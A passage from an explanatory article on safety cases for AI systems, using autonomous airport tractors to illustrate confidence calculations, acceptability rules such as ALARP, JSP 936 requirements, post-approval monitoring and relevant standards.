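They suspect that such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. With a more ordinary 95% confidence in each of seven components, multiplying the confidences gives 70% overall, while adding up the doubts and subtracting them from 100% gives 65%.

The second figure is a minimum, because it holds however the doubts are related. If all seven components would fail for the same reason, the overall confidence could be as high as 95%. The overall confidence can therefore be anywhere from 65% to 95%, depending on how the doubts are related, which the team may know little about. Barrett and colleagues note that separate lines of argument for one claim might improve the result, though they can share a weakness, just as backup channels can.

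Other methods try to show how much evidence a judgement is based on. *Subjective logic*, for example, uses three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. If nobody has tested the tractor in hail, uncertainty is 1 and belief and disbelief are both 0. After many tests with mixed results, belief and disbelief might both be near 0.5. A single probability could be 50% in either case, so it wouldn't show the difference. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies this logic to update confidence while a system is in use.

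The results of such methods may not be trustworthy. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of confidence calculations but had little success, and found some of the results implausible. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Diemert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who work on real safety cases. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods, most often peer review, recorded doubts and checklists, and had concerns about numerical ones. They came from the researchers' professional networks, so they may not represent the whole field.

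The tractor shows why a decision-maker might still want a number. Suppose the team believes that either the first row of the table is right or the last one is, and gives the last one a probability q. The expected rate is then

(1 − q) × 0.00000001 + q × 0.000001.

The result is about 0.00000006 with q at 5%, which meets the target, and about 0.00000011 with q at 10%, which does not. The doubt about the argument contributes far more to the expected rate than the first estimate does, so leaving it out would be a serious mistake. But the decision depends on whether q is above or below 9%, and few engineers could justify choosing 5% over 10%. The average also offers little reassurance, because if the last row is right, it applies to every tractor in the fleet.

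Barrett and colleagues propose making such estimates more reproducible by having language models play the experts in a *Delphi* exercise, a structured procedure for collecting a panel's estimates. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and in the earlier experiments errors were correlated across many language models. The paper is more persuasive in its broader conclusion that trying to put numbers on confidence, though difficult, can improve the case. The calculation is useful for choosing what to investigate. For the tractors, it shows that the team should spend its next month on shared failures and routes rather than on a slightly better detector. It is a poor basis for deciding that a case has passed.

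### What counts as acceptable

Even if the airport knew the rate exactly, it would still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Organisations use several rules to decide this, and the rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same tractor.

A *fixed target*, such as 0.0000001 per hour, is the easiest to apply. Everyone knows it before the tests begin, so the team cannot adjust it to fit the results. But a rate per tractor does not account for fleet size. A fleet of 1,000 that just meets the target would drive at an undetected person about once in 14 months, the same rate as the fleet of 100 in the last row of the table. A fixed target also gives the team no reason to improve the system once it meets the target.

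Under the British rule that risk must be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), the airport has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose cameras counting people on every route would keep the tractors off the walkway. With shared failures, this cuts the rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000002, which for 100 tractors prevents 0.7 events a year. If 1 in 10 of these would kill someone, the cameras prevent one death in about 14 years. If the airport values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £140,000 a year. If the cameras cost £200,000 a year, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject them, but ALARP would probably require them because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The airport would first have to consider deleting the walkway from the scheduler's map, which might reduce the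 risk nearly as much for almost no money.

ALARP's weakness is that its result depends on which measures the team thinks of and how it estimates their benefit. A team unaware of the walkway hazard would see no benefit in the cameras.

The airport could also compare the tractors with the human drivers they replace. According to paragraph 208 of JSP 936, the MOD directive, developers may be able to argue that the risk from the AI is no greater than that of the system it replaces. Suppose the airport's records show four cases in 2 million driving hours in which a driver drove at a person he had not seen. That is 0.000002 cases an hour, twice the rate in the last row. On this comparison, the tractors might be acceptable even with both problems, although their rate is ten times the fixed target.

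Four cases are weak evidence, though. Chance alone means the drivers' true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0000005 to 0.000005 an hour, so the tractors could be safer or less safe than the drivers. Drivers also may not report cases in which nobody was hurt. Even if the total risk is the same, different people may bear it. Human drivers seldom used the walkway, and the staff there never agreed to share the risk.

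Britain's workplace safety regulator combines the first two rules. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefit, and ALARP applies below it. This approach would suit the airport, with the comparison to human drivers as an extra check. The tractors would exceed the upper limit with both problems present, and they would still fail after a cheap fix to the routes because of the shared failures.

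### When the assurance itself is too uncertain

The airport can apply all these rules only if it has a usable estimate of the risk. JSP 936 also covers the case where it has none. Paragraph 206 uses the term "assurance risk" for risk that comes from the assurance process itself, for instance because requirements are imprecise, the system is too complex or its individual outputs are unpredictable. In some applications this risk will be too great, and "AI must not be adopted" in them. Where it is tolerable, developers must still match the amount of assurance work to the possible effect of a wrong output.

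Because of the burden of proof in paragraph 206, it would not be enough for a supplier to argue that nobody has shown the tractors to be dangerous. But the paragraph gives no threshold, so two officials could read the same safety case and disagree. Paragraph 139 offers some practical help. For major and higher-risk systems, it calls for a recorded and agreed argument for using AI instead of another approach. For the brake, the airport would have to explain why it chose a learned classifier over a laser scanner with fixed rules. The cover note is less strict than paragraph 206. It describes the directive as in many ways an ideal end state, and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

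Paragraph 207 guards against excessive caution. Some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs as long as the overall result is safe, and a rule that didn't allow for this would unnecessarily limit the benefits of AI. A detector that misses 1 person in 10,000 could therefore be acceptable in a tractor that moves at walking pace, even if no one can explain the misses.

EASA's 2024 concept paper sets its scope by how much authority the AI has. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and leaves "advanced automation" for later guidance. A tractor that drives itself with nobody on board would probably count as advanced automation.

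### Duties after approval

Approval rests on assumptions that can become false while the tractors are in service. JSP 936 requires monitoring of the AI's performance and of whether the operating environment is still within the system's ODD. The frequency of monitoring must suit the context. Where the AI supports important or risky decisions, an expert should also check its output.

The airport should set its thresholds before the tractors start, because it will be harder to call a result unacceptable once the airport depends on the tractors. The safety case then states what will happen if an assumption fails, for example:

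| Assumption | What the airport records | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tractor meets 0.1 people an hour | People met on each route | Daily average above 0.12 | Return to the last approved routes and find the cause |
| The brake misses few of the people the detector misses | Sensor recordings of every known miss | One person missed by both | Park the tractors in similar conditions and reassess |
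| The tractors stay within the ODD | Rain, fog and light on each road | Any reading outside the tested range | Slow down or park |
| The software is the version tested | Version numbers in every tractor | Any difference | Keep that tractor out of service |

The first assumption is easy to check, because the fleet meets enough people every day to reveal a change of route.

The second is much harder, because the detector misses only about nine people a year across the whole fleet. If the brake misses 1% of them, a shared miss should happen about once in 11 years, and if it misses 20%, nearly twice a year. Waiting for a reliable average would take far too long, but a single shared miss in the first year would be strong evidence for 20% over 1%, because it has an 83% chance of happening at the higher rate and an 8% chance at the lower one. The table therefore sets the threshold at one.

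The airport also has to find out when the detector and the brake have both missed a person. The tractor's own log shows an empty road in that case, so the airport needs another source, such as cameras on poles or reports from staff. It should make it easy for a loader to report that a tractor came too close.

After retraining a component, the team must reassess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Paragraph 172 of JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, to check that the component has not lost any abilities. The directive also requires separate data for training, testing and verification, so once the team has trained on the recordings of last year's misses, it needs other recordings to verify the result. If a supplier moves the detector unchanged to a different processor, the developers must also show that it still performs satisfactorily.

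Some of this depends on the contract. JSP 936 recommends that buyers consider access to data, algorithms and trained models throughout the system's life. Lee and colleagues point out that many application owners depend on models whose updates an outside company controls. An airport in that position could not say which version its safety case described. It should insist on notice of every update and the right to keep the old version until it has finished its own tests.

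### Where the rules and standards stand

JSP 936 applies to UK defence and deals most directly with several AI systems together. It requires consideration of cascading failures. Paragraph 174 also notes that AI always operates in a wider system, which may include other AI, and advises taking care that the AI will still perform as required in that system. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and the MOD promised a review at least every two years, so the next is due by November 2026.

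In civil aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper is a step towards formal rules. Applicants can use it to prepare for approval, but meeting it does not guarantee approval. In November 2025, EASA opened a public consultation on draft specifications and guidance for trustworthy AI. The draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, does not itself change the rules. Industry has been writing a companion standard, ED-324/ARP6983, on how to develop and approve aviation products that contain machine learning. The 2024 concept paper listed the joint committee's work on this standard as still in progress.

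ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the approach of ISO 26262 (hazards from malfunctions) and ISO 21448 (hazards without a malfunction) to AI in road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO/TS 24971-2:2026 helps makers of medical devices apply their existing risk-management standard, ISO 14971, to machine learning. ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers AI and functional safety across industries, so it may be the closest match for an airport tractor, which is neither an aircraft nor an ordinary road vehicle.

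These documents mostly address organisations that develop a product or a safety function, which helps the suppliers of the detector and the brake. But no supplier is responsible for hazards like the walkway, so the airport needs a safety case for the whole operation as well as its suppliers' safety cases.
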